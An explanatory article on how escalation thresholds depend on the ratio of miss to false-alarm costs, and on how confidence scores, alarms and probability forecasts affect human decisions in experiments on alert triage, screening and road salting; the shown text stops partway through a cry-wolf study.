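# How Confidence Displays and Other Trust Signals Change Analysts' Decisions When Misses Cost More Than False Alarms

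## What is a trust signal, and how should unequal error costs change the decision?

In many kinds of screening work, a machine scores each case and a person decides what to do about it. In network security, for example, software watches an organisation's traffic and, when something looks wrong, alerts an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles possible attacks. Suppose an alert about an odd login carries a score of "30% likely malicious". The analyst can escalate it, which starts an investigation, or close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, describe the analyst's job as making this choice for each alert.

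Closing the case on a real attack is a miss, or false negative, and leaves an intruder in the network. Escalating a harmless login is a false alarm, or false positive, and wastes some working time. Radiologists, fraud investigators and baggage screeners are analysts in the same sense, because they pursue or dismiss cases one by one, and wrongly dismissing a case usually does far more harm than wrongly pursuing one.

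A trust signal is anything an interface shows about how far an analyst can rely on a machine's output. The 30% is one. Researchers have tested several kinds:

- a bare verdict, such as "malicious" or "benign"
- a confidence score, which gives a probability for the single case
- an uncertainty label, which marks cases where the model could easily have gone the other way
- a graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, with three or more levels that each stand for a different probability of a threat ("caution" below "warning", for instance)
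- an accuracy figure, which describes the machine's record over many cases

### The escalation threshold

How probable must a threat be before escalating is the better bet? Write p for the probability that the alert is a real threat, M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm, and assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Closing the alert does harm only if the threat is real, so closing costs p × M on average. Escalating wastes effort only if the case is harmless, so escalating costs (1 − p) × F on average. Escalating is at least as cheap when

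(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio, M divided by F. When that ratio is R to 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R). The table applies this formula to the login alert, using the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| Cost ratio | Escalation threshold | Average cost of closing at p = 0.3 | Average cost of escalating at p = 0.3 |
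|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10:1 | 0.091 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 100:1 | 0.0099 | 30 | 0.7 |

With equal costs, the analyst should close the alert. At 10:1, the analyst should clearly escalate it. Closing a hundred alerts like it would save 70 wasted investigations but let through about 30 attacks, which together cost as much as 300 false alarms. Near the 9.1% threshold, the choice hardly matters (at p = 0.09, the expected cost is 0.90 for closing and 0.91 for escalating). Mistakes cost more at higher probabilities, between 9.1% and 50%, where a threat is less likely than not but closing still has a much higher expected cost than escalating.

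Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of the rule that allows correct decisions to have costs too. It replaces M and F with the difference in cost between each error and the correct decision on the same case. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives costs for a medical example: 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, 5 for an unneeded intervention, and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. A miss therefore costs 80 more than a detection, and using this difference instead of the full 95 raises the threshold from 5% to 5.9%.

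The cost ratio can also change from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse a card transaction. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing is worth $20 if the transaction is fraudulent, since it may prevent further fraud, and costs $20 in customer annoyance if it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase at just under 4%, so a single cut-off would be wrong for most transactions.

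The physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed the same rule for medicine two decades earlier. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it for a doctor who can order no further tests. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In a screening example from the US National Academies, early detection of a slow-growing cancer adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away a twentieth of a year. The ratio of benefit to harm is 10:1, so the threshold is again 9.1%.

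Some official thresholds are this low. *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) last updated in April 2026, advises family doctors on when to refer patients urgently. Its guideline group chose a 3% threshold, meaning that symptoms justify an urgent referral if about three in a hundred patients who have them turn out to have cancer. Few recommendations in the previous edition had gone below 5%. NICE explains that the group weighed its aim of improving diagnosis against the financial and clinical costs of referring more people. Under the formula, a 3% threshold implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 32 unnecessary referrals, compared with 19 at a 5% threshold. Doctors have made little use of the formula itself. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, one reason is that its thresholds look implausible beside the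 ones doctors actually apply.

The 10:1 ratio that recurs in work on alert triage has no such official standing. Chowdhury and Tanvir chose it as a representative figure for a simulation without human participants, and real ratios will differ between organisations and between alerts.

Analysts can often look further before deciding, which the simple rule also leaves out. For that situation, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Limited time is a separate problem. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) separates decisions that each affect one individual from decisions that compete for a fixed number of positive labels. A team that can investigate fifty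 alerts a day but receives two hundred above 9.1% faces the second kind. It has to rank the alerts by expected loss and work down the list, and the threshold only shows how many alerts above it go uninvestigated.

### Sensitivity, criterion and base rate

The threshold takes p as given. Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine turns ambiguous evidence into a yes or no. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In the paper's made-up figures, healthy eyes measure between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 can only come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either group. CREATE (2022), a terrorism-risk research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about algorithms that rate airline passengers.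 However accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so somebody has to choose a cut-off and accept some misses and some false alarms.

Signal detection theory describes a detector with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the detector tells threats from harmless cases. It is the distance between the average evidence for each group, in standard deviations. (In medicine, "sensitivity" often means the share of sick patients that a test detects.) The criterion is how much evidence the detector needs before it calls a case a threat. Better equipment or training can raise d′. Moving the criterion trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse, without changing d′.

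Swets and colleagues give an example of that trade-off from mammography. With a strict criterion, a radiologist detects 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a lenient criterion, the radiologist detects 95 and wrongly flags 50. Which criterion is better depends on how common cancer is among the women as well as on the costs of the two errors. If 5% have cancer, a group of 2,000 women includes 100 with cancer and 1,900 without. The lenient criterion then finds 15 more cancers and raises 570 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra cancer found. It is the better choice if missing a cancer costs more than 38 times as much as a false alarm.

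The general formula, which Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954, expresses the criterion as a likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the evidence is if the threat is real than if the case is harmless. When correct decisions cost nothing, the best criterion is

((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (F / M),

where the base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats. At a base rate of 1% and equal costs, the evidence has to be 99 times likelier under a threat before a "yes" is worthwhile. At 10:1 the figure drops to 9.9, and at 100:1 to 0.99, so that even evidence with no bearing either way is enough to act on.

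This formula is the escalation threshold in another form. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a threat before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds afterwards, and the formula gives the point where the resulting probability reaches F / (F + M). An analyst who judges raw evidence has to allow for the base rate, but one who reads a probability must not allow for it again, because a sound probability already includes it.

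A stated probability is sound if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the predicted thing happens. Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. According to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, when they announce a 30% chance of showers, showers come three times out of ten. Machine scores can be much less well calibrated, partly because the base rate can differ between training and use. Developers sometimes train a detector on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases. Elkan proved how to correct its scores for a population with a different base rate, provided nothing else has changed. On a network where one alert in a hundred is real, a score of 90% from this detector corrects to only 8.3%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, 8.3% is just below the threshold for escalating. An analyst who took the 90% at face value would therefore escalate the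 case, even though closing it has a slightly lower expected loss.

### Hit rates and predictive values

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) divides the accuracy figures that researchers have tested for a whole machine into the overall share of correct outputs, the hit and correct rejection rates, and the predictive values. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the machine detects, and the correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases that it passes as harmless. Both rates take the truth about a case as given, but the analyst does not know it. Predictive values are based on the machine's output, which the analyst can see. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real threats, and the negative predictive value is the share of "no threat" outputs that are correct.

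Du and colleagues use an airport scanner to show how much a machine's hit rate and positive predictive value can differ. The scanner's hit rate and correct rejection rate are both 95%, and 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, the scanner flags 95 of the 100 that contain a threat and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 that are harmless. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so the positive predictive value is 16%. Most people who hear "95% accurate" would expect a much higher figure. Experiments have tested which of these figures help people use such a machine.

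If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the officer should open every flagged bag, even though five alarms in six are false. Du and colleagues remark that, payoffs aside, only 16 in 100 alarms need a manual check, but the screen does not show which 16. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues show that once the payoffs are fixed, the choice to respond to an alarm depends on its positive predictive value, and the choice to act without an alarm depends on the negative predictive value. At this cost ratio, an alarm is worth checking if its positive predictive value exceeds 9.1%, and here it is 16%. If a false alarm costs 1, ignoring an alarm costs 1.61 on average and checking it costs 0.84.

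Research on alarms has separate names for the two halves of the officer's behaviour. Compliance is acting as if there is a threat when the machine raises an alarm. Reliance is not acting when the machine raises no alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, take both terms from Joachim Meyer. The distinction matters because a person can do one without the other, for example by checking every flagged bag and a good many unflagged ones as well. (Following an AI's advice in general is a looser idea that covers both.)

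An officer who complies with every alarm and relies on every silence will miss 5 threats and check 495 harmless bags over the 10,000 bags. An officer who ignores the machine and clears every bag will miss 100 threats and raise no false alarms. To compare them fairly, we can use cost-weighted loss, which multiplies the number of each type of error by its cost and adds the results. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the first officer loses 545 and the second 1,000. If both errors cost the same, the first loses 500 and the second only 100. The second officer is also right about 99% of bags, against 95% for the first. An experiment that scores the two errors alike can therefore reward officers for ignoring the machine, even though doing so would cause more damage at a real checkpoint.

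Relying on the absence of an alarm works well in this example. Only 5 of the 9,410 bags without an alarm contain a threat, a negative predictive value of 99.95%. Opening all of them would be justified only if a miss were more than 1,881 times as bad as a false alarm.

These conclusions depend on the base rate. Manzey and colleagues point out that when threats are rare enough, even a system with a high hit rate and few false alarms has a low positive predictive value, while its negative predictive value tends to rise. If one bag in a thousand contained a threat, the same scanner's alarms would be right 1.9% of the time. The officer would then do better to ignore every alarm at a cost ratio of 10:1, but to check every alarm at 100:1.

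### Why "30% likely malicious" can read as reassurance

The essence of cost-sensitive decisions, according to Elkan, is that acting as if one thing is true can be best even when another is more probable. Ordinary software does not decide this way unless someone configures it to. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a classifier labels a case positive only when its probability reaches 0.5, a default that scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal". Under that default, the classifier labels the login alert, with its p of 0.3, "benign". If the interface also shows the model's confidence in that label, the analyst sees "benign, 70%", which looks like a fairly good reason to close the case. But at 10:1, closing the alert has more than four times the expected cost of escalating it. At that ratio, a "benign"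 label justifies closing only when the confidence in it is above 90.9%, and at 100:1 only above 99%.

Wording may matter as much as the number. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) had people read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise or had "about a 20% chance" of rising. The forecast in words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than it conveyed the probability, while the forecast in numbers did the opposite. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, which implies doing nothing. A low percentage is more ambiguous, and earlier research they cite suggests it can even draw attention to the event. So "30% likely malicious" would probably reassure an analyst less than "unlikely to be malicious" or "benign, 70%", though the study tested hypothetical share purchases rather than security alerts.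 Collins and Mandel advise keeping forecasts and recommendations separate, giving the forecast as a number and the recommendation as a reasoned argument. For the login alert, the number is 30%, and the argument is that when a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, escalating does less expected harm than closing at any probability above 9.1%.

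## Do people act differently when a miss is costlier?

When a miss goes from being as bad as a false alarm to ten times as bad, an analyst's escalation threshold should drop from 50% to 9.1%. In experiments that changed the payoffs but not the display, people adjusted their thresholds in the right direction, but usually not far enough. Results from experiments that only made the task sound more serious are harder to interpret.

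### Payoffs move the criterion too little

Psychologists began paying people for correct detections in the mid-1950s. In these experiments, the experimenter sets payoffs that make one criterion the most profitable, then observes which criterion people use. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) reviews the early results. Green (1960) and Swets, Tanner and Birdsall (1961) found that people split their responses between the two answers more evenly than the payoffs warranted. Ulehla (1966) found the same with judgments of tilted lines. His participants' criteria lay between the one that would have earned the most and the one that would have produced the fewest errors.

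Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people online to judge which of two squares, flashed for 0.3 seconds, held more dots (100 against 85). In some conditions, a cue indicated that a correct answer would earn three points on one side and one point on the other. In others, the cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be right. Wrong answers earned nothing, so in the reward conditions, an error when the three-point side was correct forfeited three times as much as an error when the other side was correct. Both kinds of cue call for the same shift in criterion.

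| Cue | Shown | Median shift from neutral (left / right favoured) | Median best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 reward | before the dots | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| 3:1 reward | after the dots | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| 3:1 probability | before the dots | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| 3:1 probability | after the dots | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

For rewards, the typical participant moved only 28% to 41% of the way to the best criterion. For probabilities the figure was 70% to 79%. (The cue overstated the odds, since the favoured side was right on only 66% of trials. Measured against the true frequency, people shifted slightly too far, but they got no feedback that could have told them so.)

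We can convert these shifts into escalation thresholds, meaning the probability of a threat at which an analyst should escalate. The best shift equals the logarithm of the payoff ratio divided by d′, so someone who moves 28% to 41% of that distance when the ratio is 3:1 is acting as if it were about 1.4:1 to 1.6:1. If the favoured answer were "threat", the best threshold at 3:1 would be 25%, while the participants' behaviour corresponds to roughly 39% to 43%.

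### Why the adjustment falls short

Winterfeldt and Edwards blame the payoffs, which they call "feeble" instructions. Expected earnings hardly change near the best criterion, so people lose little by being somewhat off. In one of their examples, a correct answer earns a cent, an error earns nothing and all probabilities are equally common. Someone using any threshold between 25% and 75% would lose no more than about 8% of the best possible earnings.

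The same reasoning shows when the error does become expensive. Suppose alerts have calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an analyst uses a threshold t that is higher than the correct one, t\*. The analyst wrongly closes every alert between the two, and each of these costs p × M − (1 − p) × F more than escalating it would have. Adding up over that range gives an average extra loss per alert of

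(M + F) × (t − t\*)² / 2.

The extra expected loss grows with the square of the threshold's distance from the optimum, so small deviations matter much less than large ones. At a cost ratio of 10:1, using a threshold of 20% instead of the optimal 9.1% raises the expected loss by 14%, while using a threshold of 50% triples it.

Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested whether people choose the best criterion given how they personally weigh money and probabilities. They measured each participant's weights in a separate gambling task and calculated the best criterion for those weights. Participants' actual criteria in a visual detection task were not close to it. Their criteria were better predicted by how steeply their subjective gain rose as the criterion began to move away from neutral. So people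 seem to shift their criteria in proportion to what they feel they stand to gain, which fits the idea that they have little reason to shift when doing so barely changes the payoff.

But flat payoffs cannot explain why Zheng's participants adjusted so much less to rewards than to probabilities. In the reward conditions, expected points per trial are 1.5 times the share of correct answers when the favoured side is right, plus 0.5 times the share when the other side is right. With the stated probabilities, the multipliers are 0.75 and 0.25. The two expected-points curves therefore have the same shape, but the reward curve is twice as steep.

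A likelier reason is that people want to be right, which Winterfeldt and Edwards also suggest. Favouring the likelier answer improves both their score and their accuracy, but favouring the answer worth more points improves their score while causing more mistakes. Analysts face this trade-off when misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad, they should escalate an alert that has a 10% chance of being real, knowing that nine in ten such escalations will be false alarms.

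### Calling the task cancer screening

Real analysts seldom see a payoff table, but knowing that they are looking for tumours or intruders might be enough to make them careful. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this by describing the same task in two ways.

The 72 students, from two Israeli universities, saw a blurry grid of nine digits for one second and had to say whether it contained a 3. Half were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which showed red "target" and green "no target" messages. The others were told they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which showed "tissue A" and "tissue B" in two shades of blue. After the grid disappeared, participants could answer at once or give up 2 points to see it for another three seconds.

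Each student worked with one of three systems over 160 trials:

| System | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prone to false alarms | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Prone to misses | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, whether the error was a miss or a false alarm. Because the penalties were equal under both descriptions of the task, the experiment tests framing rather than payoffs. Spending 2 points on a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points, and that threshold was the same when the task was called cancer screening.

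The cancer framing nevertheless led to more re-checking. The increase came from the students whose system was prone to false alarms, who re-checked the most of any group under the cancer framing and the least under the tissue framing. The framing made little difference with the other two systems. This interaction only just reached statistical significance, with an average of 12 students in each combination of system and framing.

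The type of message had a larger effect than the framing. Students re-checked "no target" (or "tissue B") messages more often than "target" (or "tissue A") messages, even with the neutral system, whose two messages were equally trustworthy. Wiczorek and Meyer think people are reluctant to risk overlooking something, so a message that is right 80% of the time seems good enough to act on but not to justify doing nothing. They note that the tissue version was also a search for a 3, which may be why the difference persisted there.

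A simpler explanation may be that a second look was more useful after a "no target" message. Someone who spots the 3 in the first second has confirmed a "target" message, but someone who doesn't spot it in a blurry grid may still have missed it. The analysis also covers only how often students re-checked, so it does not show whether the cancer framing made them more willing to answer "target" in the end.

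### Is it the risk, or a general preference for acting?

Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, studied a related imbalance. Earlier work had suggested that people accept a little uncertainty when they obey an alarm but not when they contradict one. If this is because they see a miss as dangerous, the imbalance should fade in a task with little at stake. If it is because they have a general bias towards acting, the imbalance should remain.

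Günzler and Manzey gave participants a low-risk monitoring task with a neutrally named "assistant system" and access to the raw data. The system's cues were 90% correct for one group and 10% correct for the other. Someone who followed the 90% system or ignored the 10% system would be wrong one time in ten. Yet only the group with the 10% system put a lot of effort into checking. The pattern almost exactly matched that of an earlier study with a riskier task and an "alarm system", and Günzler and Manzey conclude that the bias is general.

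The comparison with the earlier study is weaker evidence than random assignment to high or low risk would have been. Lowering the risk of a task can also leave a miss just as serious relative to a false alarm, if both errors become less serious by the same proportion. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance of a miss deserves ten times as much concern as a 10% chance of a false alarm, however minor both errors are.

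Wiczorek and Meyer did assign risk at random, and their results suggest that both explanations are partly true. Students did extra checking of "no target" messages under both descriptions, as we would expect from a general bias, but the cancer description increased it. The experiment also counts against a third explanation, that people just dislike disagreeing with a machine. Students checked "no target" messages more, even though accepting one meant agreeing with the system.

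### Higher stakes for both errors

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether more pressure helps when the machine gives advice instead of an alarm. People diagnosed an invented bone disease in images of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI's suggestions. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 images. The analysis covers 52 participants, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes.

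In the low-stakes group the disease was mild and its treatment carried little risk. Participants expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive and the screen carried a warning. The bonus was £4.50, but it would shrink below 90% accuracy and vanish at 75%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

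Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more accurate and more critical of the AI. With higher stakes, participants took longer over their AI-supported diagnoses but were no more accurate, and they answered incorrectly more often on images the AI had got wrong. Under the announced rules, anyone who accepted every AI suggestion would have scored 70% and lost the whole bonus.

Thinking longer also helped only in the low-stakes group, where one standard deviation more thinking time roughly tripled the odds that a participant would keep a correct diagnosis when the AI disagreed. In the raised-stakes group, the estimated effect was close to zero. Johnson describes this as deference that grew with deliberation, but the estimates look more like no relationship between the two.

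The experiment made both kinds of error more serious, so it doesn't isolate the effect of more serious misses. A life-threatening disease makes a miss worse, and an invasive treatment makes a false alarm worse. If the two harms rise in proportion, the escalation threshold stays the same. The bonus depended on overall accuracy, so it also weighted both errors equally, and the measure of wrong answers combines missed disease with healthy cases called diseased. It is also unclear how well the manipulation worked, because both groups gave the diagnoses the same median importance rating, the maximum of 5. The results do suggest that telling people a decision matters can make them slower without making them better at spotting the machine's errors.

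### What people pay for a warning

In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) made a miss cost three times as much as a false alarm, in real money. Each of their 207 participants, in a laboratory at the University of Arkansas, could pay $5 for protection against losing $20 if a black ball was drawn. Protecting needlessly wasted $5, and failing to protect when the ball was black cost $15 more than protecting would have. A person who cares only about average earnings should therefore protect when the chance of a black ball exceeds 25%.

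In some rounds, participants also got a hint about the ball's color from a "gremlin" chosen at random from a group. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black" and some always said "white". Participants knew how many of each there were, so they knew the hint's error rates. If no gremlin in the group always said "white", a "white" hint had to be true.

When every gremlin was honest, 5% of participants bought protection after hearing "white". When the group included gremlins that always said "black", 28% did, although the danger was still zero. Participants estimated the chance of a black ball in that situation at 21% on average. False alarms had made them distrust an all-clear that was certain to be right. Research on compliance and reliance has found the same effect with alarm systems. After a "black" hint that had to be true, only 83% to 86% bought protection.

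The researchers also asked how much participants would pay for a warning before they received it. An extra false alarm wastes $5 and can happen only when the ball is white. An extra miss costs $15 and can happen only when it is black. For a buyer who cares only about average earnings, the base rate therefore decides which kind of error does more to reduce a useful warning's value:

| Base rate | Value lost if 10 more in 100 white balls cause a false alarm | Value lost if the warning misses 10 more in 100 black balls |
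|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.15 |
| 20% | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| 30% | $0.35 | $0.45 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.75 |

At each base rate, participants' bids instead fell by about the same amount for either kind of error. Participants therefore reacted too little to false alarms when black balls were rare and too little to misses when black balls were common, which is why the under-adjustment depends on the base rate.

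The evidence that people respond more to the cost of misses than to the cost of false alarms is firmer for rare threats. At base rates of 10% and 20%, an extra dollar of expected false-alarm cost lowered bids by about 42 cents, while an extra dollar of expected miss cost lowered them by about 98 cents. These figures are for risk-neutral participants with fairly accurate beliefs. At 30% and 50%, the drops were about 70 cents for false alarms and 63 cents for misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

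Ugarov and colleagues think that many participants treated the two error rates as a single measure of unreliability. Of 206 who explained their choices, 70 mentioned the share or presence of dishonest gremlins, and one wrote of buying protection if there was even one dishonest gremlin of either kind. The reaction to false alarms after a truthful "white" hint also fits this explanation. The researchers considered five others. Accounting for risk attitudes did not remove the pattern, and overweighting small probabilities could explain it only when black balls were rare. The pattern remained when they analyzed only the first base rate each person saw, which is evidence against anchoring. Curiosity about the outcome was an unlikely motive because participants learned it immediately, and allowing for people's mistakes in using the hints changed little.

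### When the analyst has to supply the costs

An analyst who sees only "30% likely malicious" has to work out how harmful a miss would be and how far to lower the threshold. The closest match in the gremlin experiment is the opening task, in which participants saw the probability of a black ball and got no hint. Only 13% bought protection when the probability was 10%, and 70% did when it was 30%, so most people chose correctly given the 25% threshold. This is encouraging for displays that give a probability for the single case, and it suggests that much of the difficulty arises when people have to derive that probability from error rates.

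But those participants knew both costs in dollars, and the ratio was only 3:1. (Experiments with weather forecasts also set unequal penalties, and varied the display too.) A security analyst usually has no agreed price for a missed intrusion. If analysts at 10:1 moved the same fraction of the way toward the best threshold, 9.1%, as Zheng's participants did for rewards, they would escalate at somewhere between 28% and 35%. The 30% login alert, which they should clearly escalate, would then look borderline. If scores were evenly spread, those thresholds would raise the total expected loss by 43% to 79%. This is an extrapolation from judgments about dots, and analysts reading a stated probability may do better.

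Reminding analysts how serious an attack would be is unlikely to close the gap by itself. People looked again more often under the cancer framing and deliberated longer when Johnson raised the stakes, but neither experiment showed that they became more willing to call a doubtful case a threat. In a busy alert queue, second looks and longer deliberation also take time that other alerts need. To escalate an alert that has a 10% chance of being a real attack, an analyst has to know that the threshold is 9.1% and accept that most escalations near it will be false alarms.

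## Do uncertainty displays help when the two errors carry different penalties?

To test whether people can combine a stated probability with the penalties for the two errors, an experiment must vary the display and penalize misses and false alarms differently. The clearest experiments of this kind come from weather and transport. On average, people made better decisions when they saw a probability, but in the weather experiments they also skipped protection more often when the threat was unlikely but still worth acting on.

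### Scoring a choice with unequal penalties

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) recommend scoring a choice by its expected payoff, given what the person knew, rather than its outcome. For example, taking an umbrella when rain is likely may be a good choice even if the day stays dry. Participants also need to know the payoffs, or they will guess at different goals. Of 39 recent studies that found flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, Hullman and colleagues judged that only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice.

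Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, use an invented example in which a person decides whether to salt a parking lot. Leaving it unsalted before a freeze loses 100 points, and salting it when there is no freeze loses 10. The ratio of the penalties is 10:1, as for the login alert, so the threshold is 9.1%. The forecast low is 5°C every night, but the forecasts vary in certainty, so the chance of a freeze is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

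A display that shows only "5°C" makes these nights look identical, so the best policy is never to salt, which loses an average of 7.96 points a night. If the display also shows the uncertainty, a perfect reader can salt on the two riskier kinds of night and lose an average of only 5.69 points. Showing the uncertainty can therefore save at most 2.27 points a night on average.

Now suppose both errors carry a 10-point penalty. The threshold rises to 50%, which none of these nights reaches, so the best policy is never to salt, whatever the display shows. An experiment that penalizes both errors equally may therefore find no benefit in a display that would be useful when misses carry the larger penalty.

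### Paying to salt a road

Participants have faced a similar choice in a laboratory task that Roulston, Bolton and colleagues introduced in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc adapted the task at the University of Washington and published their results in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments in detail.

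In the first experiment, 304 students managed a town's roads for 120 winter nights. Each night they read a forecast and either paid $1,000 of play money to salt the roads or did nothing and risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 32°F or below. They then saw the actual temperature. A miss cost $5,000 more than salting would have, and a false alarm wasted $1,000, for a cost ratio of 5:1. The threshold for salting was therefore a one-in-six chance of freezing, or about 17%.

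Each student saw one of four kinds of forecast:

- the expected low alone, such as 35°F
- the expected low and the chance of a freeze, such as 20%
- the expected low and the same chance as a frequency, "20 out of 100 days like this"
- the expected low and advice from a "Decision Support Aid", which recommended salting whenever the chance was at least 17% but did not show the chance

The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. LeClerc's main analysis covers the 150 students who got the more accurate forecasts first. The table shows how much more their choices cost per night, in expectation, than the best possible choices.

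| Forecast | Extra cost, smaller errors | Extra cost, larger errors | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| With probability | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Over both halves, adding a probability cut the extra cost by about a third, and adding a frequency cut it by slightly more. Advice made no significant difference.

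These students still did poorly at the task. On average, every group did worse than a manager who ignored every forecast and always salted would have done. On the nights with smaller errors, that manager would have paid only $76 a night more than under the best policy. On the nights with larger errors, always salting was the best policy, because the chance of a freeze never fell below 26%.

The way students were paid may partly explain this. They earned one real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount they would have had left after salting every night. Students who always salted therefore earned no real money, and those who finished below $24,000 lost none, so students had a reason to gamble. Hullman and colleagues warn against paying participants by one rule and judging them by another.

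### Fewer wasted treatments, more skipped ones

The averages don't show that students who saw a probability missed more freezes when the chance was just above the threshold for salting. LeClerc looked separately at nights with a 10% to 23% chance of freezing. When the chance was too low to justify salting, students who saw only a temperature salted 30% of the time, compared with 10% for those who saw a probability. When the chance was just high enough to justify salting, students who saw only a temperature failed to salt 51% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw a probability. Students who saw frequencies salted unnecessarily 21% of the time and failed to salt when they should have 54% of the time. Showing a probability still saved money overall because it prevented wasted treatments and led to more salting on the riskier nights.

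A forecast of 35°F sounds close to freezing, while a 20% chance of freezing sounds like it probably won't freeze. To see that 20% is high enough to justify salting, a student has to compare the cost of salting with the penalty. Only two of the 155 students who saw a probability or a frequency described making this comparison. Those in the probability group who named a cut-off put it at 31% on average, which would be right if a miss were 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. People under-adjust to payoffs in the same way in perceptual tasks.

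### Trust after bad forecasts

Students trusted the forecasts less when errors were larger. Those who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more overall, but their drop in trust was not significantly smaller than that of the other students. Seeing probabilities did keep their decisions from getting worse with the less accurate forecasts. On nights when salting was right at either level of accuracy, students shown a probability or frequency salted 64% of the time with the more accurate forecasts and 72% with the less accurate ones, while the other students' rate fell from 63% to 58%. Only the students shown the chance of freezing could see that it was higher on these nights when the forecasts were less certain.

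The order in which students saw the forecasts mattered a great deal. Among the 134 students who got the worse forecasts first, the kind of forecast made no significant difference to decisions or trust. They also rated their trust in the later, more accurate forecasts at 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Adding probabilities to an alert tool that analysts already distrust might therefore help less than the main result of these experiments suggests.

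### Better advice or fewer false alarms?

The advice already took the costs into account, so students who followed it would have made the best choice every night. LeClerc tried explaining either the arithmetic behind the 17% threshold or why following the advice pays off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved expected costs or trust. Combining the advice with a probability lowered the expected cost from $1,121 a night with the temperature alone to $1,034. But students given both still failed to salt on 60% of the nights when the probability was just above the threshold, compared with 55% for students given neither.

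People may also ignore advice because it is so often a false alarm. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this in the same task, and LeClerc's thesis gives the figures for 354 students. The penalty was now $5,000, so the correct threshold was 20%. Over 60 nights, including 18 freezes, the aid recommended salting at a different cut-off for each group.

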